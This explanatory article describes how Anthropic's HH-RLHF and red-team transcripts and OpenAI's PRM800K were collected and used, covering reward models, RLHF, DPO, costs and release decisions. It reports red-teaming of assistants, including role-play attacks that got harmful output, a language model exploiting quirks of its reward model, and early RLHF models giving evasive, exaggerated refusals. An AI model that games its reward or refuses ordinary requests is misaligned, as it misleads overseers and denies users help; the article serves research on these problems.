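# Preference, red-teaming and process-supervision datasets released by AI labs

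## What the datasets contain and why outsiders wanted them

Preference, red-teaming and process-supervision datasets contain human judgements of text written by language models. A language model first learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, which makes its writing fluent but does not make it especially likely to help, avoid harm or get arithmetic right. People therefore compare its answers, try to provoke bad ones or mark its work, and AI companies use the results to train it further. The companies keep most of these judgements private, but Anthropic and OpenAI, the American developers of the Claude and ChatGPT assistants, have published some of theirs.

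The three best known of these releases come from Anthropic and OpenAI. In 2022 Anthropic released HH-RLHF (the "HH data"), a set of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. That year it also released its red-team transcripts, 38,961 conversations in which paid workers tried to make a model behave badly. OpenAI released PRM800K in 2023, with about 800,000 human labels on individual steps of mathematics solutions written by a model.

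### What one record looks like

Suppose somebody asks an assistant how to stop a hinge squeaking. One response advises taking out the hinge pin, rubbing it with candle wax and putting it back. Another explains that friction causes squeaks and recommends a joiner. A crowdworker, a person who does small paid tasks over the internet, picks the first response. The resulting *preference pair* contains the question, the response the worker picked ("chosen") and the one the worker passed over ("rejected"), but not the reason for the choice. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen response is only better than the alternative shown, and that both may be wrong.

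Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. Suppose a worker tries to make the assistant insult a neighbour's cooking. The assistant declines twice, then writes four rude lines about a lasagne after the worker explains that the neighbour has asked for a comic toast. The worker rates the attempt 3 on a scale from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a real dataset of such attempts. Each record holds the whole conversation, the worker's rating and short description of the plan, an anonymous worker number, the size and type of the model, and automatic harmlessness scores. The rating measures how well the attack went in the attacker's own opinion, so an attempt can rate high even if the output, like the lasagne verse, is harmless.

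Step labels are the marks a person gives to each line of a model's written solution. The problem might be to find the total train fare for two adults and three children when a ticket costs 12 pounds and children pay half.

- "There are five people in the group." Neutral: true, but no nearer the answer.
- "The two adults pay 2 × 12 = 24 pounds." Positive: correct, and a step forward.
- "The three children pay 3 × 6 = 16 pounds." Negative: the product is 18.

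The model would go on to answer 40 instead of 42. In most of PRM800K, labellers stopped at the first negative step, so the labels show where the solution went wrong but don't cover the steps after it.

### How a pair becomes a score

A preference pair records which of two responses was judged better. Training also needs scores for responses that nobody has compared, and a *reward model* (called a preference model in Anthropic's papers) provides them. It is usually a language model with a small added layer that outputs a single numerical score for a prompt and response together.

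A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects these scores to human choices. If r_A and r_B are the scores of responses A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every score changes none of the probabilities, and a score of 4 means nothing without another score to compare it with. Chess ratings work on the same principle. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind the HH data, equates one point of score with about 174 points on the Elo scale used in chess.

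Training fits the scores to the human choices. The reward model scores both responses in a pair, and the formula turns the gap into a probability for the worker's choice. Training reduces the loss, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. If the worker chose the candle-wax response and it scores one point above the joiner response, the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point below, the formula gives the worker's choice only a 27% chance and the loss is 1.31. Each update raises the chosen response's score relative to the other's, and the change is largest where the order was wrong.

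The formula assumes that every response has one hidden level of quality, which each judge perceives with some noise. This assumption is convenient but strong, because if two groups of people have opposite tastes, the formula treats the responses as nearly tied. It can still predict choices well. Bai and colleagues compared predicted probabilities with choices held out of training. The predictions of a reward model trained only on helpfulness data matched those choices closely, while a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly under-confident.

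### Training with the judgements

The simplest use of a reward model is *best-of-N* sampling, where a language model generates N responses to a prompt and the reward model scores them to select the best. This leaves the language model unchanged, but every answer requires generating and scoring N responses. Ganguli and colleagues used a similar method for one of their safer assistants, which generated 16 responses each time and showed the worker the two that a reward model had scored as least harmful.

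*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) pays most of the cost once, in training. Developers usually begin by fine-tuning a language model on good examples, which means training it a little further on a small, selected set. They sample pairs of responses from it, collect human choices and fit a reward model. Then the language model answers a long stream of prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The quantity to maximise is

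average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's response probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The coefficient β sets the weight of that distance.

The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only for text like the text it learned from. Bai and colleagues demonstrated the problem by splitting their comparisons in half, fitting a separate reward model to each half, and training a language model against one of the two. At first, the answers' scores rose under both reward models. Later, scores from the reward model used in training kept rising, but the other model's scores did not keep pace. By then the language model was partly exploiting quirks of the reward model it was trained against. How much the penalty helps against this is less clear than the textbook account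 suggests, since Bai and colleagues gave it a weight of only 0.001 and thought it might be unnecessary.

RLHF is also a lot of machinery. It needs several large models in memory, constant sampling during training, and patience with an unstable procedure. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model and the reinforcement learning altogether. Their method, DPO, starts from a known result about the RLHF objective. For any reward, the ideal model takes the starting model's probability for each response, multiplies it by exp(reward/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Rearranged, the same equation gives the reward in terms of the two models:

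reward = β × log(new probability / starting probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

That last term is very expensive to compute. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in the difference the term cancels. What remains is a loss that anyone can calculate from preference pairs and two copies of a language model:

loss = −log σ( β log(p(chosen) / p_ref(chosen)) − β log(p(rejected) / p_ref(rejected)) )

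Its parts read as follows.

- p(chosen) and p(rejected) are the probabilities that the model in training gives to the two responses, given the prompt.
- p_ref is the same probability from the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting point.
- Each logarithm is therefore positive if the response has become more likely since training began, and negative if it has become less likely.
- β plays the role it had in RLHF. A large β makes a small shift in probability count for a lot, so the model can fit the pairs without moving far from the reference.
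- σ is the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with z as the gap.
- The minus sign and the outer logarithm turn a high probability for the human choice into a low loss. The full loss is the average over all pairs.

At the start, the two copies are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the formula gives the human choice a probability of 50%. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the chosen response ten times as likely as before and the rejected one half as likely. The bracket is then 0.1 × (2.30 + 0.69), about 0.30, and the probability rises to 57%. Every update makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with more weight on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model's output can degenerate without that weighting. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains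 that the reference model implicitly provides the restraint that RLHF imposes through its penalty.

DPO made public preference datasets more useful because a group with preference pairs, a downloadable model and ordinary training code could now do preference training without collecting any data. Rafailov and colleagues expected people to reuse public comparisons. However, DPO assumes that the pairs came from the reference model, and the public pairs came from a company's private model. They proposed first fine-tuning the available model on the chosen responses to bring it closer to the private one.

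*On-policy* data are judgements on responses from the model being trained or a close relative of it. (In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is whatever chooses the next action, in this case the language model.) Models differ in their phrasing and typical mistakes, so a model learns little from a comparison between two responses it would never write. Bai and colleagues had this problem in their own project. Nearly all their comparisons involved models with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and RLHF on their smaller models was harder to keep stable. Even so, models more than fifty times smaller improved. Off-policy data, which come from less closely related models, can therefore be useful, but a fixed release is on-policy only for the family of models that produced it.

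### Grading answers and grading steps

Mathematics allows a different kind of reward model, because a program can check a final answer. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) scores a whole solution and is trained on whether final answers were right. Training it requires no pairs of responses and few human labelers. In the train-ticket problem, every solution that ends in 42 counts as correct, and all others count as wrong.

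An outcome reward model (ORM) can learn to reward faulty reasoning, because a solution with two errors that cancel still reaches the correct answer. When the answer is wrong, the label doesn't show where the error is. A *process reward model* (PRM) learns from step labels and scores each step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), which introduced PRM800K, multiplies the step scores to get the probability that every step is correct, and uses that as the solution's score. Steps scored 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20 give 0.17, so one low step score makes the whole solution's score low.

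"Let's Verify Step by Step" compared outcome-supervised reward models (ORMs) and process-supervised reward models (PRMs) by best-of-N. A fixed generator writes many solutions to each test problem, the reward model selects the one it scores highest, and a program checks the answer. A more reliable reward model selects a correct solution more often. The test suits outsiders because it requires no reinforcement learning, but it only measures how well a reward model selects solutions, not what would happen if a language model trained against it for a long time.

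### What such data cost

Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic estimate that the red-team transcripts cost at least $60,000 in crowdworker pay, or roughly $1.50 a conversation. Engineers' time, model training and the computing for the conversations bring the estimate to at least $600,000.

Buying through a data vendor is no cheaper. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small. It typically runs for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and the buyer can expect to discard more of the early batches because of poor quality. Buyers hope the data will visibly improve the model by the fourth or fifth week. A team without a working RLHF pipeline may see no improvement, yet still have to keep collecting data on responses from models it has little confidence in. Vendors favour large customers and famous names, and sometimes deliver only after threats of legal action. Default contract terms often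 forbid the buyer to publish the results. This is one practitioner's account of a fast-moving market, not a survey of prices, but his figure is of the same order of magnitude as Anthropic's.

A university group might have found $60,000 for wages in a grant, but the other nine-tenths of the cost was the obstacle. Anthropic's workers chatted with live models that had to produce two responses at every turn, and few academic groups in 2022 could train or run a model of 52 billion parameters. A lab that studied only smaller models could have drawn the wrong lesson, because Bai and colleagues found that RLHF lowered the scores of their small models on standard language tests but raised those of the large ones.

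Labelling steps requires people who can follow competition mathematics. *MM-PRM* (2025), a later paper on process supervision, describes human labelling like PRM800K's as costly, slow and hard to scale. Even at OpenAI, Lightman and colleagues could not afford to repeat the collection under different conditions, so they used their largest PRM in place of human labellers in those experiments.

The companies gave reasons for releasing such expensive data. Lightman and colleagues hoped that removing a "significant barrier to entry" would stimulate alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Bai and colleagues wanted alignment data kept apart from commercial data and shared openly, because outsiders cannot check safety results kept inside separate organisations. They added that the risk of harm could be a reason to keep language models secret, but not alignment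 data. Their colleagues on the red-team paper, Ganguli and others, were less sure. They called their release a public good, but the first drawback they listed was that somebody could use the transcripts to train a harmful model.

According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how it was collected. Many newcomers avoid the expense of human comparisons by having another AI model make them.

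### The main releases

The first two dates are those of the accompanying papers.

- **2020:** OpenAI's comparisons between summaries, which Bai and colleagues later credited as a help to their own work.
- **2021:** OpenAI's comparisons between answers from WebGPT, a model that used a web browser to research questions.
- **April 2022:** the helpfulness half of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, with the harmlessness half to follow.
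- **September 2022:** Anthropic's 38,961 red-team transcripts.
- **May 2023:** OpenAI's PRM800K, together with the instructions to its labellers.
- **2025:** HelpSteer3-Preference from the chipmaker NVIDIA, which Lambert counts among the largest recent sets of human preferences.

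## How Anthropic made HH-RLHF and the red-team transcripts

Anthropic collected the data for both of its 2022 releases through much the same chat interface. Suppose a worker asks for a short speech for a retiring colleague. Two drafts appear, either from one model or from two. One is a string of generic compliments, while the other offers an opening line and asks for a story about the colleague. She picks the second and marks how strongly she prefers it, and it becomes the assistant's turn in the conversation. She tells the story, two more responses appear, and she chooses again. A conversation typically produces about four comparisons, each including the conversation up to that point.

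Bai and colleagues invited workers to ask for help with any task that needs only text, and to choose the more helpful and honest response. They told the workers that lying isn't helpful, but they didn't expect much fact-checking, and workers often preferred responses with web addresses that didn't work. The researchers dropped every comparison in which the worker gave the weakest available preference. They treated all the others as equal, so a reward model can't learn from them whether a preference was mild or emphatic.

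The red-team version of the window looks almost identical, but the worker tries to get bad behaviour out of the assistant and picks the *more* harmful response at each turn. In the lasagne conversation, the assistant refused twice before it gave in. If the two responses offered at one of those turns were a curt refusal and a refusal with a small joke about the neighbour's cooking, the worker would have picked the one with the joke and continued from there. Anthropic then reversed the labels for training, because a reward model should give the less harmful response the higher score. The response the worker picked is therefore labelled "rejected" in the pair, even though it stays in the conversation.

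### Why the harmless data go "down"

Bai and colleagues describe their helpfulness conversations as going "up" in desirability and their harmlessness conversations as going "down". The better response always becomes part of the history in a helpfulness conversation, so each new pair builds on the better earlier responses, whereas a red-team conversation keeps the worse one. By the third or fourth turn of a red-team conversation, the assistant has often already said something it shouldn't have, and both new responses continue from there.

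Anthropic asked workers who were trying to provoke harm to pick the most harmful response. This let them keep probing a weakness as far as it went, which suited the company's separate research on harmful behaviour. In early versions of the experiment, these workers had to pick the *least* harmful response, and some got confused and chose wrongly.

As a result, beyond the first turn, the data contain little about how a thoughtful assistant would deal with a harmful request, for instance by explaining what is wrong with it and trying to talk the person out of it. Bai and colleagues call such an assistant a "hostage negotiator". Their models could instead learn to refuse, which only requires recognising that a request is harmful. The researchers expected refusing to be easier to learn than being helpful, and their early RLHF models supported this. Many gave the same exaggerated replies to anything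 remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure at all. During training, one model's harmlessness scores climbed to the top end of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores still had room to rise.

They partly fixed this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in RLHF training, and they advised others who want harmless assistants to have workers pick the better response instead. The diagnosis is plausible, but they never tested it by collecting a second set of red-team data that way. Some tension between helpfulness and harmlessness would probably have remained anyway. A reward model trained only on helpfulness data did far worse than chance on the harmlessness comparisons, as did one trained only on harmlessness data on the helpfulness comparisons. A score below chance means that the model tends to score the wrong response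 higher. This can happen because the response that does what the user asks is usually the better one in a conversation about speeches but the worse one in a conversation about theft.

Anthropic's next step was to stop using human labels for harm. *Constitutional AI*, published in December 2022, describes training an assistant with AI feedback based on a short list of written principles. One stated motive was to get rid of evasive answers.

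### Three rounds of collection

Anthropic collected the comparisons in three rounds, and the models improved from one round to the next.

The *base* round used a single model with 52 billion parameters. Anthropic had used context distillation to train it to behave as if sample dialogues with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant preceded every prompt. This round produced about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-team comparisons.

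For the *rejection-sampling* round, the researchers trained a reward model on the base data and used it to filter the same language model's responses, most often 16 at a time. Workers made about 52,000 helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 red-team comparisons.

In the *online* round, workers talked to models that had been trained with RLHF. Roughly once a week, for about five weeks, the researchers added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained new reward and RLHF models from scratch, and gave workers the new RLHF models to talk to. They often ran several models at once, partly to keep the responses varied, since RLHF tends to make a model's output more uniform. This round yielded 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and no red-team data.

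The online round was meant to supply pairs in which both responses were good. Reward models have few such pairs to learn from, so their high scores are unreliable, and RLHF trains models to get high scores. The online pairs were harder to judge. The final reward model predicted the worker's choice 74% of the time on base data, 70% on rejection-sampling data and 67% on online data. The online pairs were also more useful for training. Bai and colleagues trained one model with about 44,000 base comparisons and another with the same number drawn evenly from all three rounds, keeping every other setting the same. Workers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture.

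*CLHA* (2024), a paper on a method for preference training, gives the exact sizes of the four parts that Anthropic released.

| Released part | Source of the responses | Training pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, base | Context-distilled model | 43,835 | 2,354 |
| Helpful, rejection sampling | The same model, filtered by a reward model | 52,421 | 2,749 |
| Helpful, online | RLHF models, updated about weekly | 22,007 | 1,137 |
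| Harmless, base | Context-distilled model | 42,537 | 2,312 |

The total is 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs. The round numbers in Bai and colleagues' paper match the training column. No released part corresponds to the 2,000 red-team comparisons from rejection sampling, so Anthropic seems to have left those out.

More than 60% of the helpful training pairs in HH-RLHF come from the improved models of the later rounds, whereas all the harmless pairs come from the earliest and weakest assistant. In the online round of helpful data collection, some workers could edit a model's response. When they did, the dataset pairs the edited version, as the better one, with the original. Bai and colleagues say these pairs make up under 10% of the online data, or at most about 2,200 pairs.

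HH-RLHF's division into helpful and harmless halves has helped keep it in use. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) describes 54 small reward models trained on helpful pairs, harmless pairs or both, and gives the explicit split as one reason for choosing the dataset.

### Who the workers were

Anthropic hired workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), which pays by the task, and Upwork, where freelancers can charge by the hour. On MTurk it accepted only workers in the United States who held the site's "Master" qualification. The researchers had tried a wider, more international pool, and its conversations looked considerably worse in spot checks, though the researchers did not study this systematically.

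About 20 workers had produced some 80% of the data, so Anthropic's researchers read only those workers' conversations and kept the people whose dialogues were sophisticated and varied. This group grew to around 30 "select" workers, half of them from Upwork, who received the important tasks and talked to the researchers daily on Slack. A larger pool of MTurk workers mainly did red-teaming, on a less regular schedule. Anthropic tried to pay everyone well above California's minimum wage, and it raised the rate for tasks that used rejection-sampling models after workers pointed out that those models were slow.

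Of the 28 select workers who answered a survey, 19 were white, 23 were between 25 and 44, and 20 had a degree. A large share of what reward models learn from the HH data therefore reflects the preferences of a few dozen fairly educated Americans.

Anthropic chose workers for their writing even though the product was their choices. The usual check on labellers didn't suit this work. In that check, researchers carefully label a small set of items, mix these "golden" items into everyone's work and see whose labels match. This requires many people to judge the same items, but here each worker was writing a different conversation, with models that kept changing.

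Bai and colleagues tried having workers review one another's conversations. Agreement was a poor guide to quality because workers who raised difficult subjects got responses that were hard to choose between, which lowered their marks. Workers' grades for reviewing others didn't match the researchers' own spot checks. In the end, the researchers relied on the conjecture that people who wrote well and kept the conversation interesting would also judge well. The rule was easy to apply, but they report no test of it.

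In the only direct measurement of the labels, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers on about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons. Random choices would agree 50% of the time, so this is about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Bai and colleagues call the agreement poor compared with similar projects, including OpenAI's. They also suspect the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model did several percentage points worse on it than on the full test set. Their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, possibly because a model fitted to tens of thousands of choices averages out individual mistakes.

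It is hard to say how much of the other 37% was error, because Bai and colleagues let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" largely as they saw fit. They wanted to find out whether the training technique worked, whatever the values behind it, and they hoped that variety and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give as much value for money as a smaller, carefully checked set. They also thought that researchers shouldn't decide alone how AI systems ought to behave. They suggested that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise might one day collect such judgements, with a wider public involved in its decisions.

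This would be more convincing if there had been more crowdworkers. The select workers also had more guidance than the word "undefined" suggests, since the task page linked to detailed examples and the researchers discussed difficult cases with them on Slack. Outsiders have objected to the vagueness, including Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, an audit of the dataset.

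### The red-team experiment

Anthropic collected the red-team transcripts between November 2021 and June 2022. The work fed the harmless half of the HH data, so the two releases have conversations in common, but it was also an experiment in its own right. Ganguli and colleagues wanted to know whether models become harder to attack as they grow, and which safety measures help. They used models of three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters) and four types:

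- a plain language model, with one sample dialogue to show it the format;
- a "prompted" model, with 14 sample dialogues showing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant;
- a rejection-sampling model, which filtered 16 responses through a reward model;
- an RLHF model, trained against the same kind of reward model.

The number of attacks on each was very uneven.

| Parameters | Plain | Prompted | Rejection sampling | RLHF |
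|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 1,151 | 2,044 | 1,445 | 2,498 |
| 13 billion | 2,587 | 2,174 | 1,263 | 2,292 |
| 52 billion | 1,414 | 17,739 | 1,273 | 3,081 |

Nearly half of the attacks target the largest prompted model, because Anthropic needed comparisons from that model to train its reward models. Attacks on RLHF models make up about a fifth. Ganguli and colleagues believed theirs was the only public set of attacks on a model made safer with RLHF.

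The red team consisted of 324 workers in the United States, 307 from MTurk and 17 from Upwork. The software assigned them to models at random without identifying the model. Before each attack, the worker wrote a short description of the plan. Anthropic told workers to keep each conversation to a single subject, be creative and avoid obvious profanity. Most conversations lasted one to four turns, and afterwards the worker rated the attack from 0 to 4. Each task consisted of five conversations, and MTurk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 per task. As with the HH data, a few people did most of the work, with about 50 workers making roughly 80% of the attacks.

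The ratings cluster at the two ends of the scale, with more zeros than fours, and workers counted about 35% of their attacks as successful. Ganguli and colleagues also used a reward model to score every assistant reply, and took the worst score in each conversation as a second measure of how badly it had gone.

By that automatic measure, RLHF models became steadily harder to attack as they grew, while the other three types showed no trend with size. Rejection sampling gave the most resistant models overall, although RLHF had caught up at 52 billion parameters. The researchers thought the rejection-sampling models resisted attacks largely by being evasive. The prompted models were no harder to attack than the plain ones, which surprised the team because the same sample dialogues had made models less toxic in earlier tests. Those tests used fixed prompts, whereas red-teamers could change tactics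 after a refusal.

The paper's abstract highlights the result for RLHF, but that result deserves some caution. The workers' own ratings show no clear trend with size for any type of model, including RLHF. The automatic scores do show one, but RLHF trains a model to raise that kind of score, and Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that good scores are expected "by design". Three sizes are also few points for a trend. However, the result held in a statistical check that allowed for differences in the workers' skill, in how harmful their plans were and in which website they came from.

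The workers' ratings have a weakness too, because people who read the same conversation often disagreed about whether the attack had worked. Three reviewers read each of 1,000 attacks, half on the largest prompted model and half on the largest RLHF model, and rated their success on the same scale. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.32 among the attacker and the three reviewers. It rose to 0.49 when the scale was reduced to success or failure, and to 0.55 when the attacker was also left out. The researchers call this agreement "poor to fair".

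The reviewers also sorted the 1,000 attacks by subject. The most common were discrimination, hate speech, incitement to violence, bullying, and unethical but non-violent behaviour such as lying and cheating. Attacks in that last category succeeded relatively often, perhaps because they are subtler. Child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation, terrorism and cruelty to animals were less common. The reviewers labelled many attacks "Other", so a fixed list of harms would have missed many of them. In the full dataset, the researchers also found 916 attempts to extract personal information.

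Some of the data are poor, partly because workers were paid by the task. A few workers used a sentence as a template, changed a word or two each time, and submitted each version as a separate attack. Nobody asked for malicious code, although the models had learned some programming. The release also contains no attacks that ask the model to play a villainous character, although Anthropic's staff had privately got harmful output from the RLHF model that way. The researchers did not know whether workers could tell a dangerous answer about weapons or drugs from a useless one.

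### The decision to publish

Ganguli and colleagues set out their reasons for and against release in an appendix. They wanted to provide a public good and encourage a norm of sharing red-teaming findings, so that others could fix failures sooner. Outsiders could use the transcripts to build safety classifiers, study how attacks change with model size and try to automate red-teaming. There was also a precedent in Bot Adversarial Dialogues, an earlier public set of about 5,000 conversations with smaller models, which researchers seemed to find useful.

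Ganguli and colleagues also listed the risks of releasing the data. Somebody could use it to train a harmful model, or pick out the nastiest examples to embarrass Anthropic. Readers could find the material distressing, some personal information might slip through, and attackers might learn of weaknesses in systems already in use. Companies are rarely frank enough to list bad publicity as a risk, and that risk helps to explain why few others publish this kind of material. Ganguli and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that most organisations that do red-teaming have strong incentives to keep the findings to themselves.

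The appendix does not weigh these points against each other, and the final decision was a judgement call. The team consulted academic experts and representatives of three companies that had deployed language models, who generally favoured release. The researchers still felt that they had decided "in a vacuum", and wanted a neutral forum for such questions. They had a recent example of the main danger in a model that an independent researcher had trained on hateful posts from the message board 4chan and put online in June 2022. That researcher had not needed Anthropic's data, so the example can also be used to argue for release.

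Anthropic published the transcripts in August 2022, and Ganguli and colleagues summarised the work for policymakers in a memo the following month. The data came with a datasheet, a standard questionnaire about how a dataset was made and what it is for. According to the datasheet, workers knew that Anthropic might publish their conversations without their names, and the ethical review was informal and internal. The datasheet also states that the transcripts are for research and for building classifiers that detect harm, and that they should not be used to make a model more harmful or treated as a complete catalogue of harms or attacks.

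These limits rule out fine-tuning an assistant on the conversations, which would be their most obvious use. Supervised training teaches a model to imitate text, and the assistant's replies in these transcripts are the ones that workers picked for being worse. A classifier can learn from the same text without imitating it. The harmless half of the HH data carries a milder form of the risk, because its "chosen" responses are only less harmful than the alternative, and DPO usually begins with fine-tuning on chosen responses.

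Anthropic withheld every conversation in which an automatic filter detected possible addresses, phone numbers, identity documents or similar details, even though the model had plainly invented some of them. It published the filter's code and warned that some personal information might remain. The transcripts also include only the replies that workers picked. The rejected replies appear in the HH comparisons, but only for attacks on the context-distilled model, so outsiders cannot see the RLHF models' rejected replies. Each transcript comes with its automatic harmlessness scores, but Anthropic did not release the reward model that produced them. To compare a new model with those in the experiment, a researcher has to build a different scorer and run it over all the old conversations as well.

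## How OpenAI made PRM800K

Anthropic's crowdworkers judged whole responses to requests that mostly had no single right answer, whereas OpenAI's labellers marked each line of solutions to competition mathematics problems. A program can check every final answer to such problems against a key at almost no cost. Paying people to mark each line as well only makes sense if a reward model can learn something from the marks that it can't learn from the key, which wasn't obvious in 2022.

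The main evidence came from Google's DeepMind laboratory. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on primary-school word problems. One version learned only from whether its final answers were right, and another learned to imitate solutions written by people. With an ORM helping to pick from 96 attempts at each problem, the first got 16.6% of the answers wrong and the second 14.8%. The gap in reasoning was larger. Among solutions that reached the right answer, 12.4% of the first version's contained a faulty step, against 4.4% of the second's. Replacing the ORM with a PRM, trained on people's marks for 1,560 solutions, barely improved the second version, which still got 14.1% of the answers wrong and had a faulty step in 3.5% of the solutions that reached the right answer.

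Lightman and colleagues tested step labels again, even though earlier results could have suggested that the labels weren't worth buying. They used a stronger model, nearly fifty times as many labelled solutions, and the MATH dataset, which contains 12,500 problems at the level of high-school courses and competitions.

### Writing and marking the solutions

Every solution in PRM800K came from one model, which the researchers call the generator. They started with a version of GPT-4 that had been trained only to predict text, without RLHF, and trained it further on about 1.5 billion tokens (word fragments) of mathematical material. They then prompted it for solutions to MATH training problems, kept those with correct final answers, and fine-tuned it on them for a single pass. This fine-tuning was meant only to teach the model to write one step per line, so that people could mark each step separately.

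Finding labellers was harder. In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, a talk for OpenAI's online forum, Lightman (2023) recalled that the company ended up with doctoral students in mathematics and physics who wanted work like a teaching assistant's that paid a little more. OpenAI showed them the correct final answer to each problem, which could clear up their own misunderstandings, but withheld the reference solution so that they wouldn't favour one route to the answer.

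The data record positive, neutral and negative labels as +1, 0 and −1. Labelers marked a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify, positive if it also moved the solution forward, and negative otherwise.

OpenAI's instructions for the second phase told labellers to mark even a correct step as bad if they would need pencil and paper to check it, or if it led straight into an obvious dead end. A sensible idea that eventually failed could still get +1, because OpenAI wanted the model to learn to recover from such attempts.

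The choice between +1 and 0 is partly a matter of taste. The instructions give the example of finding the last digit of 2^10000. A model might begin by listing powers of 2, such as 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The first few lines deserve +1 because they bring out the pattern in the last digits. If the list continues without identifying the pattern, the labels should drop to 0. The instructions put the change somewhere between 2^6 and 2^10 and leave the exact point to the labeller. PRM800K's labels therefore reflect a view of good exposition as well as mathematical correctness.

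### Two phases

In phase 1, the model generated several alternatives for each next step, and the labeller rated all of them. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen positive step, or from a neutral one if there were no positives. If every alternative was bad, the labeller could write a step. This method was slow. The alternatives often repeated one another, and some solutions had long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made no progress. OpenAI stopped using it after collecting about 40,000 labels, about 5% of the final set.

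In phase 2, the generator wrote whole solutions in advance, and the labeller read each one from the start and stopped at the first negative step. This saved time and kept the comparison with outcome supervision simple. For a correct solution, step labels and an answer check give the same information. For a wrong one, both show that there is a mistake, and the step labels also show where it is. Lightman and colleagues also point out that, without an answer key, a person checking whether a solution is correct has to look for its first mistake anyway, so marking steps up to that point takes about as much work as judging the whole solution.

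The two phases produced very different data.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the labels | about 5% | about 95% |
| Solutions that end correctly | 85.1% | 13.2% |
| Steps labelled correct | 58.6% | 74.1% |

The labelling procedures explain why these figures seem contradictory. In phase 1, labellers steered each solution away from bad steps, so most solutions ended correctly even though many of the steps they were shown were poor. In phase 2, OpenAI mostly picked solutions with wrong answers, which can still contain many good steps before the first error.

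Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI could give every labeller the same items to judge. Before phase 2, each labeller marked 30 screening questions for which researchers had already decided which steps could reasonably count as wrong. Only those who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time got the job. That threshold is not very strict for doctoral students, but it does test the labels. OpenAI also put 10 to 20 such questions into each later batch of work without announcing them. It dropped labellers whose marking slipped too far and used common mistakes to train the rest.

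The labellers produced 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. The commonly cited figure of 800,000 excludes quality-control questions and steps that labellers couldn't finish. The remaining labels cover about 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

### Looking for convincing mistakes

OpenAI didn't hand out phase 2 solutions at random. If a solution goes wrong in an obvious way and the PRM already gives it a low score, a person's label teaches the PRM very little. The researchers wanted *convincing wrong-answer solutions*, which end in the wrong answer but get a high score from the current PRM. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of these, and a labeller can show which. (Now and then the automatic grader rejected a correct answer, so a few good solutions slipped in.)

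OpenAI collected the labels in ten rounds, which it calls generations. In each round, the generator wrote many solutions to each problem, the latest PRM ranked them, and the labellers received the highest-scoring wrong ones. The researchers then retrained the PRM on all the labels so far and used it to choose the next batch. Letting a model choose the examples that people label is called *active learning*.

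The PRM800K repository gives one record, from generation 9, as an example. The problem is to find the greatest common factor of 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20) and 200,000. The generator's solution has 16 steps, and the labeller rated the first three.

1. A statement that the goal is the largest integer that divides both numbers. **0**: true, but it only restates the problem.
2. A suggestion to factor both numbers into primes and look for common ones. **0**.
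3. "I know that 200,000 = 2^5·10^4 = 2^9·5^4." **−1**.

The third step is wrong because 2^5 is 32, and 32 × 10,000 is 320,000. The correct factorisation of 200,000 is 2^6·5^5. A long run of correct steps follows, giving the prime factorisation of 20!, which has eighteen factors of 2 and four of 5. The solution then uses the correct method, taking the lower power of each shared prime, but applies it to the wrong factorisation of 200,000. The result is 2^9·5^4 = 320,000 instead of 2^6·5^4 = 40,000. The mistake should have been easy to catch at the end, since no factor of 200,000 can be larger than 200,000.

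Eleven of the thirteen unlabelled steps are sound, and the other two only carry forward the earlier error. A PRM trained on this record learns that step 3 is bad but nothing about the sound steps after it. The labeller also rated four alternatives to step 3. Three were harmless remarks about how to begin factoring and received 0. The fourth proposed a factor tree and then made the same error, so it received −1.

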